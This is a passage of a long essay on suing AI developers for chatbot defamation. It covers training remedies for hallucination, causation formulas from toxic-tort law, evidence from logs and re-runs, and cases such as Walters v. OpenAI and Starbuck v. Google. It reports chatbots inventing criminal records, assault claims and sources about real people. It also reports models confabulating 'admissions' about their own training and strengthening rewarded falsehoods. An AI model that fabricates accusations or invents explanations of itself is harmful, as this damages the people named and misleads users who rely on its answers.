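Kaplan and colleagues tested a way to keep both old and new. In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on facts it can already reproduce and freezes a copy. Training then continues on all the data, but it now minimises

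error on the training examples + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

where the divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the copy's, and λ sets how much that counts. The model can learn that Bergadena is in Greece but pays a price if its other predictions shift along the way.

Accuracy on old facts fell about 15 percentage points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 2 with self-distillation, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts, within 1.5 points. The researchers also tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different words. This preserved the old facts too, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

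Both methods also worked on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions. The last column of the table below is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answers.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy on old facts | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

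Self-distillation did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, so its main drawback is the computing needed to run the frozen copy during training. A plaintiff who complains that a model lost a fact it once had could therefore point to it as an attractive alternative. The contractor's complaint is different because the model never had the facts about him. Self-distillation might also preserve an existing habit of abstaining, since it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test that. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models.

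### Checks outside training

A developer or deployer can also leave the model unchanged and check its output. The best-known measure is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model along with the question. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools built this way still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. The two evaluations used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps. Retrieval also helps least in cases like the contractor's, because a search for an obscure person may find nothing useful. As Kalai and colleagues point out, accuracy scoring in training still rewards guessing when the search fails.

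Another check is to ask the model twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagree. Kalai and colleagues found that this reduced errors across the four leading models they tested, but also accuracy. The check takes three runs of the model instead of one, because the model also judges whether its two answers agree. It catches inventions that change between attempts, like the three birthdays, but not those the model repeats.

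A second model can check the first model's answers. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several listed holdings the court had cited, or whether none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only when it matched that of a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, and the cost rose by about 1%. But items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

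Whether that is a good trade depends on how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review, a ratio we can call k. Weighting wrong citations by k gives a total of 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair, so the pair is better once k exceeds about 1.1. At k = 10, the best arrangement for most of the pairs Demir tested sent more than half of all items to review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and treats these values as illustrations.

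A much narrower check could address the contractor's problem. A program could pick out answers that link a named person to a crime, a lawsuit or professional misconduct, and release them only if a retrieved document supported the claim. Most answers would be unaffected, so users would lose less than with a model that abstains more on every question. Namesakes would be the main difficulty, since a report of another man's conviction could seem to support the false claim about the contractor. Demir's results come from multiple-choice questions about court opinions, so they can't be used to predict how many false accusations such a check would stop.

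After a complaint, the developer can use ordinary text matching to block any answer that contains the contractor's name. This can take effect within hours and needs no retraining. However, the filter also blocks true information about him and about everyone who shares his name, and it misses answers that identify him by his business or address. Most importantly, it doesn't prevent the first fabrication about a person. Of the 25 fabrications in every 1,000 answers, it can stop only those about people who have already complained.

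### The developers' objections

Developers object that refusals do harm too. Suppose a different contractor really has been to prison for fraud, and a customer asks about him before paying a deposit. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" leaves the customer worse off than one that finds and reports the conviction. Caution can also make a model miss correct answers. Jev, the most cautious decision model in Demir's test, wrongly answered "none" on 26% of the items that had a correct holding, while every text-writing model did so on fewer than 8%. Jev still chose a wrong holding on 30% of the items that had no correct one.

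The right amount of caution also varies with the question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym is less harmful than an invented weight limit for a lift. In its published guidance, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't quantify the differences. A general-purpose chatbot gets all kinds of questions, so any single penalty for wrong answers will be too harsh for some and too lenient for others. This is a good argument against using one threshold for everything, but a weaker one against taking special care with accusations about named people, where the stakes are easy to recognise.

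A fix that works on one test may also fail on another, or make the model worse at other tasks. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on mathematics. This produced their best-calibrated model, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the training remedies have been tested only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a developer could reasonably doubt that a much larger commercial model would show the same gains. That objection is weaker if the developer never tested the remedies on such a model.

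Training models to abstain may not prevent some errors. Hu and colleagues asked models from four developers 500 everyday questions in which an obvious cue pointed to the wrong choice. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36.4% for DeepSeek's. The questions contained the information needed to answer them, so a model that makes this sort of mistake may not have low confidence in its answer.

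Finally, developers say that no method brings the rate to zero. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. In a later paper with two colleagues, they limited that conclusion to base models. They wrote that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database of questions and answers, use a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would answer only a fixed set of questions and sums, so the developers are right about any chatbot people would want to use. But the contractor's case rests on the difference between 25 and 12, so it doesn't require a rate of zero.

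### What was available when

A court would judge the developer by what was feasible when it trained or released the model, so the table gives the year in which each measure became publicly known.

| Measure | Publicly known | Evidence at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Before language models | Ordinary text matching |
| Training on unanswerable questions | 2018; for reasoning models, 2025 | A reading test; later, small models |
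| Retrieval | 2020–2021 | Several studies found fewer hallucinations |
| Penalties for wrong answers | By 2023 | Long used in exams; studied in hallucination research |
| Comparing repeated answers | 2023 | Detection of hallucinations without access to the model's internals |
| Stopping early or omitting unfamiliar facts | 2024 | Controlled experiments on one model |
| FSPO | May 2025 | Models of 7–8 billion parameters |
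| Rewards for honest confidence, combined with accuracy | July 2025 | One model of 7 billion parameters |
| Self-distillation | 2016; against fabrication, 2026 | Models of 1.5–8 billion parameters |
| Checking by decision models | September–October 2026 | Multiple-choice legal questions |

Publication proves that a developer could have known about a method, but not that the method would have worked on its model. Self-distillation is the clearest example. The technique is ten years old, but researchers did not demonstrate its connection to fabrication until 2026. A plaintiff who faults a developer for not using it against fabrication in 2024 is relying on that later finding.

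Developers may also have known of a problem before outsiders published a remedy. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in 2023. It shows that on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Once OpenAI had released the chart, any developer had reason to measure whether its own fine-tuning was having the same effect.

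If the contractor's chatbot was last fine-tuned in early 2024, his lawyers could point to measures the developer could have used: retrieval, repeated answers, penalties for wrong answers and, after his complaint, a name filter. They would have little published evidence on how to reward a reasoning model for abstaining. If it was last fine-tuned in 2026, they could also cite the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues, and a commercial model that declined to answer half the questions on a hard test while losing two points of accuracy.

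## Linking one false statement to one training choice

Even if the contractor proves that the last fine-tuning raised the fabrication rate and that a better training method was available, he still has to show that the model would not have falsely stated that he was convicted of fraud if the developer had used that method.

Courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs, chemicals and radiation. Lawyers in those cases distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's disease). According to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), an influential summary of American tort law, studies of groups cannot show which members fell ill because of the substance. Experiments on training likewise can show that a training choice produces more fabrications, but not which fabrications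 it caused.

### The calculation from toxic-exposure cases

Courts often bridge the gap with a simple calculation:

probability of causation = (rate with the choice − rate without it) / rate with it

With 25 fabrications per 1,000 answers after the fine-tuning and 10 before it, the result is (25 − 10)/25, or 60%. This assumes that the sentence about the contractor is equally likely to be any of the 25.

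The right "rate without it" depends on what the developer did wrong. If the developer should not have fine-tuned the model at all, the comparison is with the earlier model. If it should have used the other recipe, which produced 12 fabrications, the figure falls to 52%. The contractor argues that it should have used the other recipe, so his figure is only just above the 50% he must exceed.

| Fabrications per 1,000 answers | With the choice | Without it | Probability of causation |
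|---|---|---|---|
| Against the model before tuning | 25 | 10 | 60% |
| Against the other recipe | 25 | 12 | 52% |
| Before tuning, had the tuned rate been 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Other recipe, had the tuned rate been 20 | 20 | 12 | 40% |

The contractor would lose in the last two rows, because the result passes the civil threshold of 50% only when the choice more than doubles the rate. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on a tort-law blog, quotes a federal court in California that applied this reasoning in 1982 to a swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder. The UK Supreme Court discussed the doubling test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) concludes that the judges disagreed about the test but did not reject it as a matter of law.

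A threshold of 50% gives all-or-nothing results. At 52%, if all 25 people sued and won, the developer would pay for 12 fabrications that the other recipe would also have produced. At 40%, it would pay nothing, although its choice caused 8 of the 20 fabrications. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, notes that some commentators criticise the rule for this reason. Some compensation schemes are more generous. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) points to payments for radiation exposure, which require only that the exposure was as likely as not to have caused the harm, so exactly 50% would be enough.

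Negligence law also requires the harm to be foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises the problem that a developer cannot predict which hallucination a model will produce. Hilbert answers by comparing the model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer chooses how to weight the die, though not how it lands. False accusations against real people are a well-known kind of fabrication, so foreseeability is probably a smaller obstacle for the contractor than the 50% threshold.

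### When the formula gives the wrong answer

*Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) lists the unqualified use of this formula among expert witnesses' most common errors. The formula gives the probability of causation only under certain assumptions, several of which are doubtful for a chatbot.

The fabrication rates have to be accurate. If experts tested 1,000 answers from each version and found 25 and 12 fabrications, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% figure would run from about 5% to 76%. They would need roughly 280,000 answers from each version to raise the lower end above 50%. Civil courts do not demand that much certainty, but with a figure so close to 50%, chance in the testing could easily decide the case.

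The contractor's question also has to resemble the test questions. Green and colleagues cite a warning that an average can hide large differences: an exposure that raises a disease rate by half overall may multiply it by five in a tenth of the population and barely affect the rest. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test questions invite answers about crimes or lawsuits, and the disputed version fabricates on 3 of them while the version trained with the other recipe fabricates on 2. On the remaining 900, the counts are 22 and 10. The totals are still 25 and 12, but the probability of causation for accusations like the one against the contractor is only 33%.

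Another assumption is that the training choice adds fabrications and prevents none. A different recipe might prevent 18 of the 25 and introduce 5 new ones about other people. The rate would again be 12, but the chance of sparing the contractor would be 18/25, or 72%. The formula would then understate that chance.

In disease cases, the formula also fails if the exposure only brought forward an illness the person would have developed later. Something similar can happen when many customers ask about the same man. If 200 customers ask, and each answer has the average chance of containing a fabrication, the disputed recipe would produce at least one fabrication about him 99% of the time, and the other recipe would do so 91% of the time. The training choice probably caused the particular answer that lost him a customer (52%), but without that choice, customers would probably still have received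 some fabrication about him. The chance that they would have received none is 8%.

Evidence about the individual can also raise the figure. Suppose the chatbot can search the web, and 6 of the fabrications per 1,000 under either recipe occur because a search returns a page about a namesake. If the records show that no search took place for the contractor's customer, those 6 are subtracted from both rates, and 52% becomes 13/19, or 68%. Even the losing figure of 40% would rise to 8/14, or 57%. For such reasons the American Law Institute draft calls a strict requirement of doubled risk "usually inappropriate". Courts should let both sides present evidence about the particular case, and much more of it can be available for a chatbot than for a disease.

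### Recovering the prompt and the logs

Investigators need the exact conversation before they can test anything. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a model's behaviour varies between trials of the same prompt and between paraphrases of it. A customer's screenshot shows the last question and answer, but usually not the deployer's standing instructions, the documents a search returned, the model version or the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Investigators need those details from the developer or the deployer, and retrieving them takes some staff time if the records still exist. If the records have been deleted, or the customer misremembers the question, investigators can only test a reconstruction of the conversation.

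Investigators can also use the log to see whether the customer provoked the falsehood. "Is he reliable?" is a neutral question, while "Why did he go to prison for fraud?" assumes the accusation. A developer will argue that whoever asked the loaded question, whether a customer or a lawyer hunting for a bad answer, caused the result. Investigators can check by trying neutral and loaded wordings on both versions of the model. If the accusation appears only with the loaded wording, the developer has a good argument, but it is incomplete because the model trained with the other recipe might have corrected the assumption.

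### Re-running the prompt on saved versions

Once experts have the conversation, they can run it many times on the model as it stood before and after the fine-tuning. A single run proves little because the model picks tokens partly at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that a model could have given a range of answers to a different prompt, each with its own probability. The same applies to a different version of the model. Even complete knowledge of both versions would ordinarily yield only a probability, whereas in a disease case the probability reflects ignorance about what happened inside one body. This is a good reason for courts to accept a probability as evidence about the fine-tuning.

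Suppose the experts run the customer's prompt 10,000 times on each version of the model, and the accusation appears 40 times after the fine-tuning and 5 times before. The probability of causation for this prompt is 35/40, or 87.5%, even if the average across other questions is different. The counts are small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 68%. If the accusation never appears in 10,000 runs, the customer may still be telling the truth, because a statement that the model makes once in 100,000 runs would usually not appear in 10,000.

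Repeated runs take little computing compared with training, and checking the answers for one specific accusation is easier than checking them for fabrications in general. Someone with access to the model can sometimes calculate the probabilities directly instead, which works best for short answers. A reasoning model can reach the same accusation through many different intermediate steps, so repeated runs are usually more practical there.

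The closest published example of such tracing is Atmakuru and Goyal's *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026). They trained six openly available models by reinforcement learning on factual questions, saved eight versions of each during training, and tracked individual false statements in the models' reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning were rewarded whenever that answer was right. To test whether a model had absorbed a false statement, they gave it a multiple-choice question whose options were that statement and three invented alternatives.

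After a model was rewarded for an answer containing a false statement, later versions chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average than the version just before the reward. The increase was just as large for statements the model had retracted later in its reasoning. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

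Training can therefore strengthen a particular falsehood as well as raise the general rate. The contractor could request a search of the answers the model produced during training. An answer that accused him of fraud and earned a reward would be much better evidence than an average. But a private contractor is unlikely to appear in training questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a statement from a list does not mean the model would write it unprompted. The effect was also modest. Random picking among four options would select the statement 25% of the time, and a rise from 25% to about 30% gives a probability of causation of only 16%. Extracting one set of statements cost about $35, not counting the training.

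Re-running is impossible if the developer has deleted the earlier version. If the developer made several changes between the two versions, the experts measure the combined effect and learn little about the disputed choice.

### Retraining with one change

To isolate the effect of the disputed choice, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning from the earlier version of the model, changing only that choice. Kaplan and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning a model with and without unfamiliar facts. Their comparison can still be challenged because leaving out those facts also halved the training set. Gekhman and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping their training sets the same size.

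This is the most expensive test. Repeating one training stage for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model would take less than nine days, but a commercial model may need far more computing. The order of the examples and the answers sampled during training also vary by chance, so a careful expert would want several copies of each version. The contractor needs the saved starting model, the training data, the reward program and the settings, or an order that the developer run the test under a neutral expert's supervision. If the developer already tried the other recipe and kept the result, no retraining is needed.

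When training changes interact, even a perfect experiment may not attribute most fabrications to any one of them. Suppose the last fine-tuning combined a new reward with new example answers. The reward alone would have raised the fabrication rate from 10 to 14, and the examples alone from 10 to 13, but together they raised it to 25. Removing only the reward would prevent 12 of the 25 fabrications (48%), and removing only the examples would prevent 11 (44%). Removing both would prevent 60%, but neither change passes 50% by itself, so the contractor narrowly loses if only one of them was careless.

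Developers may also argue that fabrication starts in pretraining. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that the activity of certain units inside models distinguishes hallucinated answers from true ones. These units were present before fine-tuning, and instruction tuning changed them little, which supports the view that fine-tuning does not create the underlying mechanism. But the legal question is whether the accusation would have appeared without the developer's choice, and a later training stage can make an existing mechanism produce fabrications more often.

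### Separating search errors from model errors

If the chatbot searched the web before answering, the error may have come from the search results. Experts can run the prompt with the original results, with search turned off, and with accurate results about the right man. If the accusation appears only with the original results, the search probably supplied a misleading page. If it appears just as often with search off, the model can produce it without search results.

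These runs cost little more than the earlier ones, but they need a stored copy of the search results, because web pages and search rankings change. The deployer may have the only copy. In the contractor's case, the deployer could be the home-repair website, which might also be the better defendant if it chose a poor search tool. The test is least decisive when both the search and the training contribute to the false statement. For example, the search might return an ambiguous page about someone with the contractor's name, when a model trained to abstain would have declined to connect that page with the contractor.

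### When only the developer has the evidence

Plaintiffs who skip an available test risk losing their case. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) mentions a 2025 Illinois trial that a drug company won against a cancer patient who had not been tested for a genetic mutation. A developer could similarly fault a contractor for never re-running the prompt on the earlier model, but that would be unfair if the developer had refused to provide that model.

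Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. European Union rules on disclosure and presumptions address the same imbalance. A presumption would help most where the developer deleted the earlier version, because neither side could run the best test. It would also make some developers pay for fabrications that their training choices did not cause, so the case for it is strongest when the developer could have kept the evidence cheaply.

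### Released models and chatbot "admissions"

A plaintiff without access to saved versions may compare two publicly available models. Applying the formula to OpenAI's published rates of 33% for o3 and 16% for o1 gives a probability of causation of 52%. But any difference between the two models might explain the gap.

Epidemiologists call this confounding. In an invented study from Green and colleagues, 6.9% of drinkers develop emphysema, compared with 3.4% of non-drinkers, because the drinkers are more likely to smoke. Among smokers the rate is 8.1% whether or not they drink, and among non-smokers it is about 2% either way. Researchers can ask people whether they smoke and correct for it, but outsiders rarely know what else a company changed between two models.

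Courts accept observational studies of disease partly because deliberately exposing people to suspected poisons would be unethical, as the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains. A developer can retrain a model without that ethical problem. Comparing released models may justify a request for the developer's files, but it is a poor substitute for retraining the model with the disputed training choice changed.

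A chatbot's own account of its training is even weaker evidence. If asked why it accused the contractor, the chatbot might answer that its developer had rewarded guessing, but it generates that explanation in the same way as any other text. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters without giving it a record of the changes, so unless the training text or the prompt describes them, the explanation has no source and may be another fabrication. The chatbot "admission" in the defamation suit *Starbuck v. Google* raises this problem. A leading question can make a chatbot admit something that it might deny if the question leaned the other way. The reward program and the engineers' messages about it are much better evidence of what the developer rewarded.

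## Defamation claims in the United States

The contractor's most direct claim is defamation. Evidence about training matters mainly to fault, but it also bears on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Training evidence cannot prove "publication", meaning that the customer received the sentence, or that the sentence referred to this contractor and not a namesake. Court records are a better way to show that he has no conviction.

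As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights nonprofit, had filed. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT described Walters as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, although nobody had accused him of that.

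Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. He had seen ChatGPT invent things and had read its warnings about errors. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes Riehl knew the accusation was false.

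Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In November 2024 the company asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the undisputed evidence can support only one result. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that Judge Tracie Cason granted the request on 19 May 2025. She held that Walters's claim failed on the statement itself, on fault and on damages.

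On the first point, Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Such a reader knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, had seen the warnings, and would not have taken the accusation as "actual facts" without checking it. The output therefore had no defamatory meaning.

Goldman's blog points out that almost no one could sue over a chatbot's false statements if a warning were enough by itself. But Cason relied on more than the warning. The contractor's customer had no inside knowledge and no training cut-off to make him suspicious. He asked a home-repair website about a tradesman, as the site invites people to do. The answers are free of fabrications 97.5% of the time, and a general warning does not identify the other 2.5%. A newspaper could not escape a libel suit by printing on its front page that some of its articles may be wrong.

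A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute argues that the ruling gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat output as a "sole source of truth". If courts gave such warnings no weight, companies would have less reason to make them prominent. It would probably be fairest to consider which warnings this customer saw and where. A line in the terms of service should count for less than a notice, placed beside the accusation, that the chatbot found no source for it.

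Training can also affect this question in a way that is awkward for careful developers. A model that often says "I don't know" gives users a reason to trust it when it does answer. The recipe with 12 fabrications per 1,000 answers would produce fewer false accusations, but readers might more reasonably believe those that remained.

### Why knowing that ChatGPT errs did not prove negligence

Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. Cason answered that this argument would make the company liable for every mistake, however much care it took to prevent mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this would be strict liability, whereas Georgia law requires negligence.

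She also found that Walters had not shown what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. He had proved that the product made errors, but offered no evidence of how to make fewer. A comparison of training recipes could provide that evidence. The contractor would argue that the developer could have used a recipe with 12 fabrications per 1,000 answers instead of 25, not that it should have stayed out of business. He would call an expert to say that a reasonable developer would have used that recipe, and the ruling leaves this argument open.

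OpenAI's expert, Dr White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations and called its efforts "industry-leading". Walters did not try to rebut him. Goldman, on his blog, is dismissive of the whole lawsuit but sees a difficulty in relying on industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice that courts then measure it against. Smaller developers might fail a test that OpenAI would almost certainly pass.

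Because he was a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than more likely than not. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) put his public-figure status in the first heading of its facts, and Walters himself said that 1.2 million people heard each 15-minute segment of his show. Cason found that he was at least a "limited-purpose" public figure, meaning someone who counts as a public figure in connection with a particular public debate they have joined. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false.

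A company's general efforts to reduce hallucinations are a good answer to the charge that it doesn't care whether its model's output is true, but they would be a poor answer to proof that it knew about a particular falsehood and let its chatbot repeat it. Walters did not try to show that. According to Goldman's blog, the ruling implies that any effort to reduce hallucinations rules out actual malice, but that would go too far.

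Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss, also required actual malice for a statement on a matter of public concern.

The ruling comes from a state trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. Its reasoning on negligence is sound, but Walters had a weak case because the only reader was sceptical and he suffered no losses. A plaintiff with better facts could accept everything Cason wrote about general knowledge and still win.

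### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of these statements was true. It asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, but the court refused on 24 July 2026 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

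That decision only lets the case proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A Delaware judge deciding a motion to dismiss accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts require more, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. Google also conceded, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that either.

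Starbuck's strongest allegations are that Google had notice of the problem. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, that month.

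He then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both messages. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came afterwards, between 14 August and 17 October.

Neither side gave the court those messages, and their contents may matter a great deal. Adams thought they might have identified the same 22 representations. The messages were sent before those answers existed, but they may have covered earlier answers with the same accusations. If Starbuck's messages mentioned the Capitol attack, he can argue that Google's products repeated a known falsehood four times in August. If they did not mention a shooting, they are much weaker evidence about the 17 October answer that he had shot a man in the leg.

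Starbuck must also show who at Google knew. Courts require a plaintiff to "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, and he cannot add up what different employees knew and attribute it to the company. Those people are easy to name for a newspaper article, but for a chatbot's answer they could be the engineers who set the reward, the managers who approved the release or the staff who handle complaints. Google argued that a message to its lawyers was not notice to the people in charge of the output. Adams replied that running such a product is a team effort, and that the lawyers might be among those responsible.

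Google relied heavily on *Walters*, without success. Adams noted that Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, and Adams declined to assume their content or who had seen them. The two states' laws may also differ on what a reader must believe. In Georgia, Riehl's disbelief of the accusation counted against Walters. In Delaware, a plaintiff need only show that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, so one recipient's scepticism does not necessarily defeat the claim.

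### The chatbot's supposed admissions

Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built its AI to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. The support he offers is the chatbot's own statements to that effect. Proof of this claim would be the clearest possible link between a training choice and actual malice, because the developer would have intended the falsehoods.

Adams declined to throw out the allegation. She wrote that, before any evidence was in, it was possible that the program could examine its own design and had accurately reported what it found, that its makers had engineered it to defame Starbuck. She called the theory "sensational" and said the court could revisit it after discovery.

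When the suit began, Volokh had already called such admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), doubting that a program's statements about facts or law are evidence of either. He has the better argument, since a model has no record of why its developer trained it a particular way. If Google did train its models to disparage political opponents, the training files would show it, and Starbuck's lawyers can now request them.

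His evidence of publication has the same problem. The chatbot told him that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a program he accused of constant lying. Adams again thought the program might be right, but warned that proving who received the statements might be difficult. Google's usage logs would be far better evidence than the chatbot's figure.

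Two strangers also approached Starbuck and asked about things they had read in Google's AI products. His lawyer conceded that he would probably have to name them later so they could testify. They matter because Google says nobody was misled. Brittain (2025) reports that the company accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements, which his lawyer, Krista Baughman, called "victim blaming". If the logs show that he or his lawyers obtained most of the 22 answers themselves, those answers may be evidence of what the model tends to do, but they did not lower anyone's opinion of him.

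Adams also counted the chatbot's invented sources in Starbuck's favour, since courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That rule does not carry over easily to chatbots, because a reporter who invents a source knows he is doing it, whereas a model can fabricate a newspaper article without anyone at the company knowing. Invented sources are better evidence of negligence, because a program can check whether a cited article exists before the user sees it.

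### Keene, Wolf River and the settlement with Meta

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. He says that in May 2025 one summary stated that he was serving life in prison, citing a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Another said he had murdered three women. The series is about Keene's efforts to get a suspected serial killer to confess, so AI Overviews may have confused him with the suspect.

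Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take an Overview as fact, according to Mealey's report *Google* (2026). Durkin found that he could not settle this on a motion to dismiss because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Google has made the same argument in Germany, where a Munich court rejected it.

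Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that he complained twice in May 2025 and again after a further statement in late June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI platform. It also alleges that on 15 June 2026 an Overview again said he was serving a life sentence. If he can prove all this, he has stronger evidence than Starbuck on one important point, because Google would have acknowledged the error before its product repeated it.

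His newer allegations are less uniform. He says that in September 2026 one Overview described him as a former drug "kingpin", and another stated that he had received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that in the complaint he denies any gun crime and rejects the word "kingpin". Telling a company about a false murder conviction does not obviously alert it to an error about guns. Google may also argue that some of these statements are substantially true, since minor inaccuracies don't matter under defamation law if the damaging part is right.

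Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims losses. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts, according to the complaint, and that the company is seeking more than $100 million. Four of its officers are also suing. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, which reproduces Volokh's commentary on the case, says that, according to the complaint, none of the pages the Overview linked to reported such a lawsuit.

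Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026 without ruling on the merits. Of these plaintiffs, Wolf River most resembles the contractor. If the court treats it as a private figure, Wolf River will have to prove only negligence, and evidence about how Google trained and checked the system could become central. The cited pages existed and may still exist, so an expert could also test whether the program misread or ignored them.

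Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over different false statements by its AI. Meta settled by hiring him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, though the full terms are undisclosed, according to PPC Land. The settlement creates no precedent and contains no finding about Meta's training or fault, but it may have shown other plaintiffs that such a claim has some bargaining power.

Plaintiffs are also testing defamation law on AI-generated images. Quinn Emanuel describes a class action filed against xAI in January 2026, in which a woman alleges that its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised fake images from photographs she had posted. She argues in part that the images gave a false impression of her. In such a case, the lawyers would have to establish what factual claim a viewer would take from an image before addressing any question about training.

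### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over their users' posts. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a customer writes on a review site that a contractor is a fraudster, the contractor can sue the customer but not the site. The protection does not cover information that the service created or developed, even in part.

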